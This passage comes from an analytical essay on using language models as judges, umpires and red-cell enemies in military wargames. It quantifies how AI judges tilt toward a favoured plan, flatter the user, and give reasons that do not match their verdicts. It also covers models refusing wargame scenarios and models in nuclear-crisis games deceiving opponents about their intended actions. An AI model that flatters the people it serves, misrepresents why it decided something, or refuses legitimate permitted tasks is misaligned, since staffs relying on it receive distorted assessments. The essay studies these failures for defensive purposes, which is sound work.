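Some changes in scores will also be due to chance. Epstein had AI judges rule a second time on 378 actions from a scripted game, with the dice rolls unchanged. The judges changed 3 to 6 percent of the pass-or-fail results when they started from a difficulty set by the rulebook, and 14 to 16 percent when they set the difficulty themselves. These figures come from rulings on actions and don't transfer directly to a planning matrix, but they suggest that a defined scale would make a model's scores steadier, and that a staff should score each plan several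 times before treating a one-point difference as meaningful.

### Order, length and a model's own writing

An AI judge can favor one plan even if it has no information about the commander's preference. Researchers have known about such biases since they began using language models as judges. Epstein recounts that Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80 percent of the time, but also identified biases toward answers in certain positions, longer answers, and the judge's own answers. Wang and colleagues (2024) showed that changing the order of the answers could change the verdict. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models that were better at recognizing their own text showed a stronger preference for it.

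All of those experiments used models that are now well out of date, so while they are good evidence that the biases can occur, they don't reliably indicate how large the biases are in a model that a headquarters would use in late 2026. More recently, LongJudgeBench (Chen and colleagues, 2026), which Epstein also summarizes, found that AI judges were unstable across scenarios when they assessed long texts, averaging more than 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A plan with its annexes can easily be that long. But the study didn't separate the causes of the instability, so it doesn't show how much came from order or length.

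**Order bias** is the easiest of these biases to test. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 to the total of whichever plan it reads first. Plan A wins 3.4 to 3.3 when it is listed first, but Plan B wins 3.5 to 3.2 when the order is reversed. Averaging the two runs puts Plan B ahead 3.4 to 3.3, which is its true lead of 0.1. A staff that lists the commander's favorite first and runs the comparison once would not notice the bias. The staff also can't safely assume that the judge favors the plan listed first, since Nguyen and colleagues found that claims had more influence when they came later in a prompt.

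Running the comparison in both orders cancels a position bonus only if the bonus is about the same size each time. It also doesn't remove the influence of the commander's preference, because a sentence praising Plan A is in the prompt in both runs. The number of possible orders rises from two for two plans to 120 for five. With five plans, the staff can settle for five runs in which each plan takes each position once.

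**Length** matters because the commander's favorite, Plan A, is usually the plan with the most work behind it. If the judge also scores longer texts higher, Plan A benefits from both the staff's extra attention and the extra pages. The staff can put every plan into the same template with the same word limit, but a cut may remove the paragraph that explains how the boats reach the ford, and padding Plan B adds words without improving it. To test for this bias, the staff can add a page of true but irrelevant text to Plan B and score it again. If the score rises by more than it varies across repeated runs of the original, length is raising the score.

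**A model's preference for its own writing** could affect how it compares a plan it wrote with one that officers wrote. At the bridge, the commander might develop Plan A with the planning tool while two captains write Plan B on a whiteboard. If the same tool compares the plans, it may favor Plan A partly because it wrote the text. The Army's newer version of COA-GPT both writes and compares plans, but nobody has published a test of it for this bias. The bias should matter much less if the tool wrote both plans.

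A staff could use a different developer's model to judge the plans, or to rewrite both in the same style before they are judged. But a rewrite can drop details or make a weak plan sound better, so an officer would need to check it against the original. Different models may also share some biases. Many headquarters will have only one approved model, and the practical answer there may be for officers to score the plans before they see the model's scores.

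Several judges may be better than one. Epstein reports that Verga and colleagues (2024) found less bias, and closer agreement with people, when they replaced a single large judge with a panel of smaller ones from different developers. How the staff combines the scores also matters. Suppose four judges give Plan A a 2 for losses and a fifth, sycophantic judge gives it a 5. The average is 2.6, which raises Plan A's total to 3.38 and puts it ahead of Plan B. The median, or middle score, is still 2, so Plan B stays ahead. Acharya and colleagues (2026) recommend a more elaborate kind of median for this reason and list sycophancy among the ways a single judge can distort an average.

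The median of five judges' scores protects against one or two bad judges, but not against a mistake most of the panel shares. According to Epstein's summary, Roy and colleagues (2026) warn that judges can agree closely and still be easy to exploit. If all five judges receive a prompt that calls Plan A "the general's concept", all five may score it generously, and their agreement will make the result look more trustworthy.

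## How an AI umpire can raise the favored plan's odds

An officer can question each of the few judgments a model enters in a planning matrix. In a wargame, the model makes dozens of rulings, and each one changes the situation for the next. An AI umpire can therefore favor the commander's plan by too little in each ruling for anyone to notice.

### One move through the umpire

Epstein runs exercises on software that logs every ruling, and his account of it is unusually complete. A player submits an action with a claimed chance of success, arguments for and against, and its effects if it succeeds. The umpire uses these to set a difficulty from 1 to 20 and a modifier. The software rolls a 20-sided die, and the action succeeds if the roll plus the modifier reaches the difficulty.

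In the strictest version, a rulebook does all of the umpire's work:

difficulty = (100 − claimed percentage) ÷ 5 + 1, rounded to a whole number

modifier = arguments for − arguments against, kept between −3 and +3, plus any adjustment for resources

At the bridge, a captain submits the night crossing and claims an 80 percent chance of success, which sets the difficulty at 5. If the arguments for and against balance, any roll from 5 to 20 succeeds, which covers 16 of the die's 20 faces. Each face is worth five percentage points. If the captain claims 85 percent, or thinks of one more argument in favor, a roll of 4 also succeeds.

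A rulebook that leaves no discretion can still pass on someone else's bias. The captain may have asked the planning tool to write the claim and the arguments after it had spent the morning improving Plan A. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of language models as legal advisers, found that models could adopt a client's version of events without checking it and then support it with real legal knowledge, which the researchers call "professionally packaged error." A tool that has been working for blue might argue for the ford in much the same way.

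When a model umpires, it sets the difficulty and the modifier itself. In Epstein's software it reads the scenario, the action, the arguments and its own earlier rulings in the same game, so the wording of one ruling can affect the next. Suppose the crossing succeeds on the die roll. The umpire might write "The battalion is across," or "The battalion crosses unseen, and the defenders are still watching the bridge." The longer version adds details that the roll didn't determine, but an umpire that reads it next turn has good reason to raise the odds of cutting the road and taking the bridge. Raising both to 90 percent is enough to bring Plan A level with Plan B.

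*LUDOBENCH* (2026) shows that a little backstory can change a model's decisions in Ludo, a board game simpler than a wargame. Researchers had six models choose moves from identical board positions, with and without being told that an opponent had recently captured one of their pieces. With the backstory added, Qwen-Plus changed 33 percent of its decisions and DeepSeek-Chat 20 percent, while the other four models changed between 0 and 6 percent. The models were playing rather than umpiring, and some of the changes may have been ordinary variation.

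### Umpires that tell a story

Some AI umpires use no dice. In 2024 IQT Labs released Snow Globe, a free program in which language models play and umpire open-ended wargames. The example is dated, since the small model its developers liked best could run on a gaming laptop. But *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) includes Snow Globe's instructions, which show how innocent wording could favor a plan.

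Snow Globe keeps a running text record of the game. Each player model generates a plan from this record, and the umpire model then writes what happens next. Hogan and Brennen describe the umpire's job as narrating what could reasonably happen "as the players' stated plans are carried out." The umpire's instruction begins, "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative."

In the developers' sample game, the leaders of two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, quarrel over a breakaway province. Azuristan's president plans talks and a stronger border, and Crimsonia's premier plans diplomacy and support for the province. In the umpire's account, both leaders carry out their plans and no step fails. Problems arise instead because some of the province's leaders change sides and ethnic tension spreads. The developers had added the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" to produce such events.

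Treating a decision as carried out works well enough for a political crisis, because a president who decides to open talks can usually open them. But a brigade can order a battalion across a river and the battalion may fail to cross. An umpire told to weave Plan A into a story may assume the crossing succeeds and put the setbacks elsewhere in the story.

The wording treats blue and red alike, but it could still help whichever side has written the fuller plan. If the staff submits five detailed steps for Plan A and the red cell submits two lines about sending reserves, the umpire has far more of Plan A to include. The staff may later submit only a first draft of Plan B. Hogan and Brennen did not test for this effect, so it is an inference from the wording.

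They also count output that departs from the players' stated plans as a common fault. They mostly mean cases where the umpire invents new plans for the players, which is a real fault. But a developer who corrects it too broadly could end up with an umpire that seldom lets a plan fail.

Hogan and Brennen tested the wording of the players' prompts. They gave each leader either a "dove" goal of avoiding war at all costs or a "hawk" goal that permitted war, and ran each combination 20 times. Two doves went to war in one run, a dove and a hawk in four, and two hawks in 14. The developers warn against trusting the raw frequencies, and the direction is unsurprising because the hawks were allowed to fight. Still, changing a sentence or so in each player's prompt made war the usual result instead of a rare one.

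Faculty at the U.S. Army War College have used language models in a similar way, according to the college's online journal, War Room (2026). In a three-day exercise about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, student teams submitted plans for each side, and the faculty uploaded both and asked a model to recommend an outcome. The first time, they gave it no criteria, so it generated its own, including how each side balanced risk against decisiveness and how well each worked with allies. This was close to free adjudication, although the faculty kept the final say.

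For large battles, the faculty decided the outcome themselves and had the model write the loss reports. In one report, the Chinese lost about 70 percent of two amphibious brigades in a failed landing. The model wrote those losses after the faculty had decided that the landing failed, but a reader would naturally take them as the reason it failed. This does little harm in a classroom, where the faculty openly adjusted outcomes to give students particular problems to solve. If a staff tested the commander's plan this way, the loss figures would be based on the umpire's decision but would look like separate evidence for it.

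An umpire that narrates outcomes can avoid much of this by setting odds for each step and rolling a die before writing the story. This also gives reviewers the odds to check.

### Why no single ruling looks wrong

If the umpire counts one extra face of the die as a success on every step of Plan A and treats Plan B fairly, the chance of success on each Plan A step rises from 80 to 85 percent. That raises the whole plan's chance from 33 to 44 percent, above Plan B's 41 percent.

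In log-odds, the measure that Atwell and colleagues used in *BASIL*, each of Plan A's rulings has moved by

log(0.85 ÷ 0.15) − log(0.80 ÷ 0.20) = 0.35

That is slightly less than the 0.40 shift that a user's opinion caused in GPT-4o mini. Applying a shift of 0.40 once, to the whole plan, raised Plan A from 33 to 42 percent. An umpire that rules on each step separately could apply it five times, raising Plan A to 46 percent. Even the smallest shift in *BASIL*, 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, would raise Plan A to 38 percent if it affected every step.

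An umpire can bring Plan A level with Plan B by raising the odds of each Plan A step to 83.7 percent, which takes less than the full five points. If the umpire also lowers Plan B's odds, even smaller changes are enough. Adding 2.5 points to every step of Plan A and subtracting 2.5 from every step of Plan B puts Plan A ahead, 38 percent to 36.

An officer who would have given the crossing an 80 percent chance of success is unlikely to dispute 85. The umpire can justify the higher figure by pointing out that there is no moon, that the boat crews have rehearsed, or that the enemy was slow to react last week, and all of it may be true. The extra face changes the ruling only when the die shows a 4, which is one roll in 20. Over the whole plan, the five extra faces turn a failure into a success about one time in nine.

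The tilt shows in which plan the umpire's rulings favor, and seeing it takes more than one ruling. An umpire that was merely unsure would sometimes give 75 percent, and its rulings would help Plan B as often as Plan A.

### How much rulings change anyway

Even a collection of rulings is hard to interpret, because an AI umpire sometimes rules differently on the same action. To measure this, Epstein took 378 actions from nine games of one exercise and had several umpires rule on them using the original die rolls. The exercise was about a break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its players included investigators, a regulator and rival labs, and they all followed fixed scripts. Since the actions and die rolls stayed the same, any change in the results had to come from the umpire.

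He compared rigid adjudication by the rulebook's formula, semi-rigid and free adjudication by a single model, and adjudication by a panel of four models. The four models ruled separately, using the same prompt as the free umpire, and he used the median of their odds.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each umpired alone, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6 joined them on the panel. In one case, a player claimed a 60 percent chance of success and rolled a 10. Under the rulebook, the difficulty was 9 and the roll got a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. When Gemini ruled at its own discretion, it set the difficulty at 12 and gave no bonus, so the action failed.

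The table gives two of Epstein's measures. The first is the correlation between the odds players claimed and the difficulty the umpire set. At −1, a higher claim always comes with a proportionally lower difficulty, and near 0, the claim barely predicts the difficulty. The second is the noise floor, the share of outcomes that changed when the same umpire judged the same actions again.

| Method | Umpire | Correlation of claim and difficulty | Noise floor |
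|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Rulebook | −1.00, by design | 0% |
| Semi-rigid | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.93 | 6.1% |
| Semi-rigid | Claude Opus 5 | −0.65 | 2.9% |
| Free | Claude Opus 5 | −0.41 | 15.9% |
| Free | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.31 | 13.5% |
| Panel | Four models | +0.09 | Not measured |

These figures for Opus come from runs inside an agent program, which adds its own instructions. When Epstein called Opus directly, the correlations were −0.60 for semi-rigid and −0.14 for free.

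Umpires at either end of the correlation column can favor the commander's plan. An umpire near −1 adopts whatever the player claims, including claims the planning tool has inflated. An umpire near 0 relies on its own assessment, which may lean toward the commander.

The difference is clearer in the noise floors. Free adjudication raised Gemini's noise floor by about 7 points and Opus's by 13, and neither umpire was steadier under it in any of the nine games. Keeping the rulebook's difficulty number doesn't fully explain this, because Opus was steadier than Gemini even though it kept that number in only 16 percent of its semi-rigid rulings, compared with Gemini's 93 percent.

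If these rates held at the bridge and each ruling changed independently, a staff that submitted Plan A's five steps to a semi-rigid umpire twice would see at least one ruling change 14 to 27 percent of the time. With a free umpire, at least one ruling would change more than half the time.

A five-point tilt changes the outcome of 5 percent of rulings, which is within the range of the noise floors for semi-rigid umpires and about a third of the noise floors for free umpires. **An umpire could therefore reverse the staff's recommendation while changing fewer rulings than a free umpire changes by chance.** Counting changed rulings will not reveal the tilt, but over many rulings favoritism keeps moving outcomes in the same direction, whereas noise moves them in both.

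Researchers who study sycophancy also have to distinguish the effect of pressure from random variation in a model's answers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replays a model's earlier answer word for word and asks for a verdict again, sometimes after a line of pressure and sometimes with that line deleted. If the model changes its answer equally often in both cases, it is inconsistent rather than sycophantic.

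### Forty changed rulings and almost the same score

Epstein also compared each AI umpire with the rulebook. The panel changed 40 of the 378 outcomes but raised the number of successes by only 8, from 271 to 279, so it must have turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Opus, ruling freely inside the agent program, changed 47 outcomes for a net gain of only 9 successes.

Checking whether an umpire passes too many moves will miss much of its bias toward one plan. If the umpire lets Plan A's night crossing succeed when it should have failed, and makes Plan B's rush on the bridge fail when it should have succeeded, it changes which plan wins but not the overall success rate.

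Under free adjudication, noise would account for a little over half of the changes, leaving 4 or 5 percent of outcomes where the umpire's judgment really differed from the rulebook. Replacing Opus with Gemini changed about 3 percent of outcomes beyond noise, but nine games are too few to confirm that effect.

The number of rulings behind a finding also affected how stable it was. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 190 rulings and held in all nine games on every umpire's first run. Another rested on 15, and its count changed for every umpire that Epstein ran a second time. Plan A's success rests on five rulings, any one of which can make the plan fail.

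Epstein's study is the best available measurement of how steady AI umpires are, but it is unreviewed and covers a single exercise. The players were scripted and could not respond to a ruling. There were no correct answers or human umpires to compare with, so nobody can say which rulings were right. For example, the rulebook and all of the AI umpires were more generous than the players' own claims, but the study can't show whether that was leniency or good judgment. Epstein also founded a consultancy that sells wargames, and he discloses that Claude wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the text, which he then revised. Most importantly for a commander's staff, he never told an umpire which side anyone wanted to win.

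### When the judge knows whose side the user is on

No published military test has varied the commander's preference, so the closest evidence comes from two experiments that changed only the user's role in a dispute.

Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, asked four models to settle a bet between the user and a friend over a factual question. They used 100 questions, put each claim in both positions, and repeated every prompt 50 times. The user was right in half of the bets, so a fair judge would rule for the user 50 percent of the time. Averaged over four versions of the prompt, Gemini 2.5 ruled for the user 56 percent of the time, GPT-4o 53 percent, Mistral Large 45 percent, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 43 percent.

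Two of the models were biased against the person asking, but this bias disappeared when Ben Natan and Tsur removed the bet and users simply asked whether they were right. They suspect that training for fairness makes some models overcorrect when a third person stands to lose, but they didn't test this. A wargame also has a loser, so an AI umpire might underrate the commander's plan, which would distort the odds just as badly as overrating it. The effect may be weaker, though, when the loser is an enemy battalion rather than a friend who lost a bet. All four models are now old, and a staff would have to measure which way its own umpire is biased.

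Gemini backed the user's wrong answer more often when the user's claim came last (23.9 percent of the time) than when it came first (12.5 percent).

Farzi, Dietz and Carton made an even smaller change in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*. They took arguments between Wikipedia editors that each ended in one personal attack and replaced one editor's username with "Me." When "Me" was the attacker, the share of verdicts that blamed the attacker fell from 67 to 59 percent. When the researchers also hid the attack, the share fell from 48 to 38 percent. But answers to whether the conversation ended in an attack changed by less than one percentage point.

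It may be safer to ask an AI umpire narrow questions. "Do the boats reach the far bank before dawn?" is closer to the plain question, while "How well does the crossing go?" resembles the question about blame. A plan written in the first person ("we cross at the ford") may also be judged more favorably than one written in the third person ("1st Battalion crosses at the ford"). However, Farzi and colleagues used three small open models and GPT-4.1 mini, and the newer commercial models that Isley and colleagues tested on moral disputes hardly favored the storyteller.

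### Bounded rules

Epstein's evidence suggests that semi-rigid adjudication is a good remedy for noise, but it limits favoritism only if the umpire has very little room to adjust rulings. Even a rule that lets the umpire move each ruling by only one face of the die permits the tilt that raises Plan A's chance of success to 44 percent. With three faces per step, the umpire could raise the chance of success to 95 percent for every step and 77 percent for the whole plan.

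Limiting the umpire's adjustments across the whole plan would work better. If the umpire may add only one face in total, Plan A's chance of success rises to 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80, or 35 percent, and Plan B stays ahead. The rule would need an exception for new evidence, because an umpire that learns of guards at the ford should be able to cut the odds from 80 percent to 40. The umpire would have to name the evidence so that an officer could check it.

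The starting number matters as much as the limit. Epstein's rulebook takes that number from the player's claim, though he acknowledges that rigid adjudication at the Naval War College uses tables built from independent data. A staff with records of past river crossings should base the number on them. For an operation without good precedents, the staff could ask officers who didn't write either plan to estimate it.

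Epstein also suggests having software check everything it can, and stating how much of the result the judge controls. At the bridge, a program could count the boats, the fuel and the hours of darkness, so that the umpire couldn't rule that a battalion crossed in boats it doesn't have. The umpire would then decide less, but the two plans are so close that even a small share of the result could determine which one wins.

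### Panels

A panel is good protection against one eccentric umpire. When Epstein removed one of the four models and took the median again, 3.8 percent of outcomes changed, and no model mattered much more than the others. At the bridge, suppose some members of a four-model panel favor Plan A and say 85 percent for each step, while the rest say 80:

| Members who favor Plan A | Median for each step | Plan A's chance |
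|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 33% |
| Two | 82.5% | 38% |
| Three or four | 85% | 44% |

Taking the panel's median removes the tilt if only one of the four members leans toward the commander's plan, but keeps all of it if three do. Epstein's panel members all received the same prompt, so any hint of the commander's preference in a prompt like his would reach all four. Withholding the preference from the panel would reduce the tilt more than adding members would.

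Models can also share a weakness even when no commander has hinted at a preferred plan. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, researchers at the National University of Singapore had 14 models judge feedback on high-school students' faulty programs. The models recognized more than 96 percent of the correct feedback but less than 25 percent of the incorrect feedback. A panel of such judges might unanimously accept a weak argument, which would help whichever plan came with the most arguments.

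In Epstein's study, disagreement among the panel's members did not help identify the rulings that differed from the rulebook's. The correlation was only 0.02, though he had expected the rulings with the widest spread of opinion to be the most likely to differ. No member answered "not sure" in any of the 1,511 rulings, although the option was available.

### Recorded reasons

An AI umpire's written reasons give reviewers something to check, but they may not be what produced the ruling. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small open models as judges of paired summaries. Most of the tests gave both summaries the same content and varied only the labels, which attributed each summary to a language model or to older software, or added a credible-looking but meaningless badge. Verdicts often moved toward the label or the badge. The explanations changed a great deal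 even when the verdicts did not, and in two of the models they often echoed the labels. A note calling Plan A "the general's concept" could affect an AI umpire in the same way.

Having the judge consider set criteria before deciding did not reliably fix the problem and sometimes made it worse. When the researchers padded one summary with repetition, verdicts shifted toward it by 4 to 11 percentage points if the judge simply decided, and by 9 to 14 points if it worked through criteria first. Criteria such as completeness may have given the judges a basis for rewarding length.

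A third procedure did much better. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the text, and could not change them. It then scored the summaries using only those notes. Padding moved these verdicts by at most 2 points. In another test, the researchers showed the judges false labels and then corrected them. Judges using the other two procedures changed 76 to 85 percent of their verdicts, compared with 5 to 22 percent for those working from locked notes. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and gave no confidence intervals, so the size of the benefit for a wargame umpire is unknown.

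At the bridge, the umpire would first list the facts that affect the crossing, such as the depth of the ford, the number of boats and the last report of sentries, each with its source. It would set the odds only after the list was locked. An umpire biased toward Plan A could still list the moonless night and omit the noise of the boat engines. The staff can guard against that by letting the red cell add facts before the list is locked, provided the red cell is really trying to stop the crossing.

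## When a language model plays a weak enemy

Even a fair umpire can rule only on the moves that the players make. If the enemy never fires on the ford, the battalion gets across, and the later rulings show only how the brigade might do against an enemy that makes little effort. A red cell is soft when it plays the enemy as weaker, slower, more predictable or more cooperative than the evidence warrants. This is harder to spot than a generous ruling, because an attack that never happens leaves no entry in the log for an officer to question.

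### Measuring softness

A staff can put a number on softness by testing the same plan against two enemies:

softness = the plan's chance of success against the AI enemy − its chance against the strongest enemy play found

Against the AI enemy, Plan A has its usual 33 percent chance. Then an intelligence officer notices that the enemy had rocket launchers within range of the ford and never used them. Suppose a rocket strike on the boats would cut the chance of a successful crossing from 80 to 50 percent:

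Plan A with the strike: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20, or 20 percent

Softness: 32.8 − 20.5 = about 12 points

Playing the enemy too weakly is most likely to change the choice between plans when the model does it more against one plan than another. Suppose the enemy also has a good response to Plan B, such as moving its guns during the night. That response cuts the chance of silencing the guns from 80 to 50 percent, and Plan B's chance of success from 41 to 26 percent.

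| What the AI enemy does | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses both answers | 33% | 41% |
| Finds both answers | 20% | 26% |
| Finds only the answer to Plan B | 33% | 26% |

Plan A does better than Plan B only when the AI enemy resists Plan B strongly and Plan A weakly. An AI enemy that knew the commander's preference might do this, but so might one that happened to be better at defending bridges than at watching fords.

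The figure is a minimum, because someone may later find a better strike. It should also count only moves that the real enemy could make with the forces and information it would have. An enemy that had read Plan A could wait at the ford with every gun it owned, and the staff would learn little from the plan's failure. The strongest play isn't always the most likely, so a staff can reasonably test a plan against what the enemy will probably do, as long as it doesn't present the result as the plan's chance of success against the enemy's strongest play.

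Researchers at Zhengzhou University in China have published something close to this measurement. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, describe a system that writes plans for air strikes on a defended target and tests them in a two-dimensional simulator. They ran plans written by the language model Qwen3-Max-Thinking against three opponents, with these average results in the easier of two settings:

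| Opponent | Plans that succeeded | Shots fired | Hits | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, a general language model | 66.67% | 62.33 | 10.00 | 0.67 |
| A basic opponent labeled "No_Brain" | 6.67% | 64.71 | 12.20 | 2.05 |
| IFPV's own opponent | 4.00% | 103.56 | 16.64 | 2.11 |

GLM-5 was a weaker enemy than IFPV's own opponent by 63 points. It was also far weaker than No_Brain. It fired almost as often as No_Brain and scored nearly as many hits, but it brought down only a third as many aircraft, perhaps because it spread its fire.

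The GLM-5 row may rest on only three runs, since all of its figures are multiples of one third. Two successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent. Even so, if GLM-5 had been as hard to beat as IFPV's own opponent, the plans would have had only about a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding at least twice in three runs.

A weak enemy can also make a poor plan look better than a good one. Of the five planners the researchers compared, IFPV's own produced the best plans, which succeeded 62 percent of the time against the tough opponent in the same setting. Qwen produced the worst, but its plans succeeded 67 percent of the time when GLM-5 played the enemy.

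### Six routes to a soft enemy

A language model can become a soft enemy in at least six ways, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Route | What it might look like at the bridge | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly assumptions in the enemy's data | Red's file repeats blue's belief that the enemy is slow at night | Mostly inference |
| One model or conversation playing both sides | Red reads why blue expects surprise, and duly acts surprised | Mostly inference |
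| Refusals | Red declines to fire on the boats, and the software records a quiet turn | Measured, but not in enemy play |
| Trained agreeableness | Red makes threats but never sets an ambush | Measured in fictional villains |
| Vague goals | Red reacts to each move with no plan for keeping the bridge | One wargame and a few runs of another |
| Over-rational play | Red leaves as soon as its position looks poor | Experts' opinions of one wargame |

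Blue's assumptions easily get into the data given to an AI enemy, because the most convenient description of the enemy is the estimate written by blue's own intelligence section. That estimate records what blue believes about the enemy and omits whatever blue hasn't discovered. If blue's scouts have missed the enemy's rocket launchers, an AI enemy working from the estimate won't have any, although a real enemy commander would know about them.

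If a model plays red in the same conversation in which it helped write Plan A, it can make the enemy too strong or too weak. The plan reveals the ford, so the model may guard it from the first turn. But the conversation also includes a page on why the defenders will be looking the other way, and the model may play red as if that were true. Using a separate conversation removes that page but not the model's habits. If the model rarely uses rockets against boats when it plays blue, it may not use them when it plays red. Huang and colleagues avoided using GLM-5 as the opponent for plans that GLM-5 had written, because the results would have been ambiguous.

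Some older evidence suggests that a single model is poor at producing disagreement. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of American officials discussing a crisis with China, with one model writing the lines for everybody on a team. The simulated officials made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. The researchers called the result "farcical harmony". However, colleagues have more reason to agree than enemies do, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5.

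### A chatbot as Russia

The fullest public test of an AI enemy against human players took place in November 2025 at George Mason University's National Security Institute. Wolfe (2026) reports in *Playing the Adversary* that fifteen defense attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries played five turns against an off-the-shelf ChatGPT model. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

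The organizers wrote a prompt that gave weights to Russia's priorities and institutions, with the most weight on Putin's regime. It also had the model subtract an escalation penalty, which was the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Each turn, the model had to produce one national decision. A gamemaster checked it for obvious errors but didn't rewrite it.

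The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia praised much of the model's play. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged media footage and began deniable underwater operations. That response was strong enough to split the NATO players, some of whom wanted to keep pushing while others feared losing the argument in public. Reviewers recognized Russia's habit of applying pressure while staying short of open war.

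Their main criticism was that the model's Russia was too sensible. It never made a nuclear threat, never acted out of anger or pride, and never risked a clash in the hope that NATO would back down first. The model also lacked a clear aim. At one point it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which seemed unrelated to Russia's goals. Participants thought it sometimes kept up its pressure whatever NATO did. That may be the most serious of these faults for testing a plan, because an enemy that doesn't react to a plan can't exploit its weaknesses.

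Wolfe blames the caution partly on the institute's own escalation penalty, which "inherently rewarded caution", and partly on the tendency of language models to write like a reasonable committee. Such a penalty can decide the enemy's move by itself. Suppose an AI enemy at the bridge scores each option by multiplying its risk by a weight and subtracting the result from its benefit. Firing on the boats has a benefit of 8 and a risk of 6, and sending a patrol has a benefit of 4 and a risk of 1. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 changes the enemy's choice from firing on the boats to sending a patrol.

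Risk weight of 1: firing scores 8 − 6 = 2, and the patrol scores 4 − 1 = 3

Risk weight of 0.5: firing scores 8 − 3 = 5, and the patrol scores 4 − 0.5 = 3.5

The enemy sends a patrol in the first case and fires in the second, and the only difference is a number that someone on the staff typed into the prompt. An officer might have a good reason to choose the higher weight, since real enemies do fear escalation.

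One flaw in the George Mason game made Russia stronger than the real country, because the model's forces never suffered from broken equipment, corruption or garbled orders. But the prompt gave no separate role to Russian military intelligence, and Wolfe thinks this may have reduced the aggressive covert operations that the agency is known for. The model also received the same scenario information as the NATO players, and nobody tested how that affected its play. The institute had only one game and no human red team for comparison, so it could not separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the model's training. Nobody searched for stronger Russian moves either, so the game does not measure how weakly the model played.

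Playing the enemy as too rational would matter if the enemy could blow up the bridge. An enemy commander who weighs gains against losses might keep the bridge standing as a way out, then withdraw across open country when a battalion appears in the rear. A commander ordered to keep the brigade from using the bridge, whatever the losses, might destroy it, and both of the brigade's plans would fail.

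### Villains and refusals

Training that makes a model pleasant might also make it worse at playing an enemy. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 18 model versions play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Other language models deducted points each time a portrayal didn't fit the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

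By far the biggest drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily meaning harm. This result is more worrying for a wargame, because an enemy commander need not be wicked but must single-mindedly serve the other side. Yi and colleagues also found that models tended to replace scheming with bluster. In one scene, two master manipulators were supposed to probe each other for weaknesses, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout at each other instead.

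Yi and colleagues blame safety training for the models' weak villains, but they didn't compare the same models before and after it. Their results by trait also don't fully fit that explanation. Deceitful and selfish villains drew heavy deductions, but loyal paragons drew slightly heavier ones (3.43) than cruel villains did (3.33). To test Plan A, a general's staff needs an enemy who remembers to fire the rockets, even if the character is dull.

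Refusing to answer is a cruder failure, and how often models refuse depends heavily on the questions. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) put 519 multiple-choice questions about the laws of war, rules of engagement and military ethics to 21 models. Only six models refused any, and the most any model refused was nine (1.7 percent). But Johns and colleagues had screened the questions to avoid violence, and a model playing the enemy in a wargame can hardly avoid it.

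Refusals were more common when models had to recommend military action. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 8.1 percent, while the six open models refused between 0.7 and 5.1 percent. The paper dates its tests to January and February 2026, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5.4 Pro until March, which casts some doubt on the GPT figure. The models were also planning for the side they advised rather than playing an enemy.

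If an AI enemy refused the rocket strike in a random 18.4 percent of games and the software recorded each refusal as a quiet turn, Plan A's chance would average 23 percent instead of 20. That is a small error, but refusals are unlikely to be random. In the WARBENCH tests, all three commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any of the similarly violent scenarios set in the former Soviet region. A model that refuses a scenario once may refuse it every time, which would put Plan A's chance back at 33 percent. A person reading each turn would notice the refusals, but in thousands of automated runs the software would have to stop and report them. It would have more trouble detecting a model that chose a milder attack without refusing.

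### When models play aggressive enemies

In other experiments, language models have played aggressive enemies. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from it. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when losing. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports a 95 percent rate of tactical nuclear use in these games.

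The models also deceived one another readily, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training has made them too honest to play an enemy. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. Once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually acted more violently than it had announced. Portraying a deceitful character in dialogue and deceiving an opponent in a game may be different skills.

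But the games also produced a very soft player. The table gives wins and losses, leaving out each model's game against itself:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
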